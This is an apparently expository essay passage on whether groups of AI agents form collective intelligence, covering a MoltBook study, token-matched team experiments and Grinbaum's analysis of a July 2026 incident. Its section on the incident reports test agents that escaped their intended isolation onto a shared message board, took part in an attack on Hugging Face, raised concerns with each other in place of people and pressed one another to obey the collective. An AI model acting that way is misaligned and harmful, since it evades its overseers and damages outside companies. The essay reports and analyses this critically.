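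Only 35 of the exam questions received comments. The discussions reached the right answer on three of those, while the two models working alone got five and seven right. The numbers are too small to show that discussion did harm. Li and colleagues also gave the comments to nine models as extra material, after removing any outright answers. Three models did better with the comments, five did worse, and one did the same.

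These tests mostly measured whether agents replied. Nobody had told the agents to answer strangers' exam questions, and a person who posted the same questions on an ordinary social network might also get few useful replies. The arithmetic task shows that agents could combine facts from several sources when they did reply. The study is therefore weak evidence about agents that have a reason to work together.

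*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no true society of AI agents exists yet. Its definition requires a large population of agents that have their own goals, are free to decide, share rules and keep interacting. Discussions on MoltBook rarely go beyond a single reply, so it hardly meets the last requirement. The definition also excludes a programming team of a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, because all three serve one goal. Turchin's definition of a metasystem would include that team, because it requires control but doesn't require members to have their own goals.

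### Teams with the same budget as one agent

Adding agents usually adds computing power, which can improve results without any coordination. If an agent solves a problem 20 percent of the time and a program can recognize a correct answer, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer 89 percent of the time, whether ten agents try once each or one agent tries ten times.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same total budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organization. One kind of team simply combined the results of agents that had worked separately. In the others, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or both. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared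 with one agent.

| Type of task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best financial teams succeeded 63 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 percent. Small differences in the table mean little, especially for software and command-line tasks, where each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

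Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator can combine what they find. The game tasks, however, are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To build a wall, an agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the building to three different agents, although only the building needed to be done separately.

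The agents in most teams ran on the same model, so the single agent is a fair stand-in for the best member. The financial teams therefore passed the strict test, and did so without extra tokens. But most of their gain came without interaction. Teams whose agents never communicated did 57 percent better than one agent, and adding a coordinator raised success by only about another 15 percent (1.81/1.57). Communication mattered more in web research, where agents that worked separately did 35 percent worse than one agent and agents that debated did 9 percent better. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of communication, because the separate agents' answers were combined without being compared or put to a vote.

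The fixed budget also explains some of the losses. Runs averaged 4,800 tokens. A single agent took about 7 turns, so it had some 670 tokens per turn, while teams with both a coordinator and debate took about 44 turns and had about 110. These teams might have done better with a larger budget, so the study shows that coordination takes tokens away from the task, but not that large teams can't win.

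Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents generally stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The office tasks are an exception, and six types of task are too few to establish this threshold. But if the pattern holds, teams will add less as models improve. The strongest models in the study were from 2025, and newer ones can do more alone.

The study also reports that teams without communication amplified errors 17-fold, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4-fold. These figures are estimates of the extra work that failures cause, based on the text the agents wrote. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53 percent for one agent to 63 percent for teams without communication.

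The largest teams in this study had nine agents, and one model did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents building web applications, while total use kept rising as the team grew. This result only concerns token use, so larger teams might still build better applications. Neither study can show what a thousand agents would do.

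### An unplanned message board

A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills and intended each to work alone, but the agents found a place where they could leave messages for each other. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated what followed, and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum interpreted their findings in *The Hermon Moment* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

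A group of 1,200 agents has about 719,000 possible pairs. A shared board made it unnecessary to contact each agent separately, and the group produced about 58 messages and files per agent. This is coordination through a shared medium, as in Heylighen's theory. Rules also developed around the board, as agents used labels to show who owned a task and to pause, block or stop work. Agents copied the labels they saw others using, which made those labels more established. The board is therefore a clearer example than Wikipedia of institutions that nobody planned, although the agents had learned words such as "veto" and "owner" from human writing.

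Some agents became coordinators and handed out tasks. When one coordinator passed its accumulated work to another, the second took over much of the organizing. But no single agent was in charge, and the most visible coordinator was not the main one behind the attack.

Some agents risked ending their own runs to obtain information for others. One wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning and then tried to delay. After another agent reminded it of its commitment, it ended its reasoning with a promise to comply. An agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused its behaviour. The investigators also relied on AI to search roughly 1,300 long transcripts, and nobody knows how typical the selected exchanges were.

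Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, which is software, from "the Board", a higher-level social entity that he thinks the agents formed by using it. He gives four reasons:

- Nobody had set out to create it.
- Its conventions and projects outlasted individual agents.
- It had different roles within it but was still one entity.
- Agents treated its rules and requests as reasons to act.

He doesn't consider the Board a person or a conscious being, and it had no clear membership and no single procedure for making decisions. He compares its independence from its members to that of a queue or a market.

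That comparison shows how modest the claim is. People in a queue follow a rule that none of them made alone, and the rule survives as people come and go, but a queue isn't intelligent. Grinbaum makes a good case that the agents created a form of authority over themselves, but his four reasons would apply equally to a group that solved problems worse than its members do alone.

The title of his essay refers to an ancient Jewish text in which 200 angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum expects people to retell a gradual process like this one as a single founding event, and press reports soon described a "hive mind". He worries that blaming the collective could draw attention away from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

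### Turchin's definition applied

Turchin and Joslyn's definition requires a metasystem to have a mechanism that controls both what its subsystems do and how the whole system produces them. The forecast of a jump in collective intelligence also depends on whether the new system lasts and can do what no single agent could.

| Case | New mechanism of control? | Does it last? | Can it do more than one agent? |
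|---|---|---|---|
| Voices inside a reasoning model | No, there are no separate systems to control | Until the answer is finished | No comparison is possible |
| Designed team with a coordinator | Yes | As long as someone keeps running it | Yes, on tasks that divide well |
| MoltBook | Hardly any | The platform does | No sign of it so far |
| July message board | Partly | Longer than individual agents | Probably, in some respects |

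The message board meets the first half of the definition better than the second. Its conventions and coordinators steered many agents, though others disobeyed. Some agents raised concerns on the board instead of with people, so part of the control over them had moved from OpenAI to the group. But OpenAI's tests had started the agents, and the coordinators recruited from those already running. Grinbaum describes no mechanism that controlled the number or kinds of agents.

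The incident is strong evidence that the agents coordinated, but weak evidence that they formed a higher-level intelligence. The risky experiments are the best evidence that the group could do something new. An agent whose run ends can't use what it learned, but the others can if the result reaches the board, so a group can try things that would be pointless for an isolated agent. But a single agent could get part of the same benefit by saving notes for a later run. Hundreds of agents also had far more computing power than one, and nobody has compared them with the same number working separately.

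Evans and colleagues' self-copying agent fits Turchin's definition almost word for word, since it decides how many copies to make. But the metasystem lasts only until the job is finished, and a busy user could start dozens in a day. Turchin's definition is broad enough to include many such small transitions, among them the compiler and the army, and these are no reason to expect a jump in collective intelligence.

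MoltBook is a problem for Turchin's law of branching growth, under which units multiply after a new control mechanism appears. The platform reached two million agents with very little control above them, because software is easy to copy. One case doesn't refute the law, and a defender could call the platform's own software a control mechanism. But if agents can multiply this easily without effective control, a rapid rise in their number isn't evidence that a new level has formed.

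None of these groups controlled people, so none formed the level above humanity that a global brain would require. The groups could still be early versions of a higher intelligence among machines, and researchers could test this with harmless problems in a sealed environment. They would give the same total computing power to one agent, to many separate agents whose answers are pooled, and to the same number of agents sharing a message board, then repeat the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. If the agents sharing a board suddenly began to solve much harder problems at some group size, and the separate agents did not, that would be the first direct evidence of a threshold.
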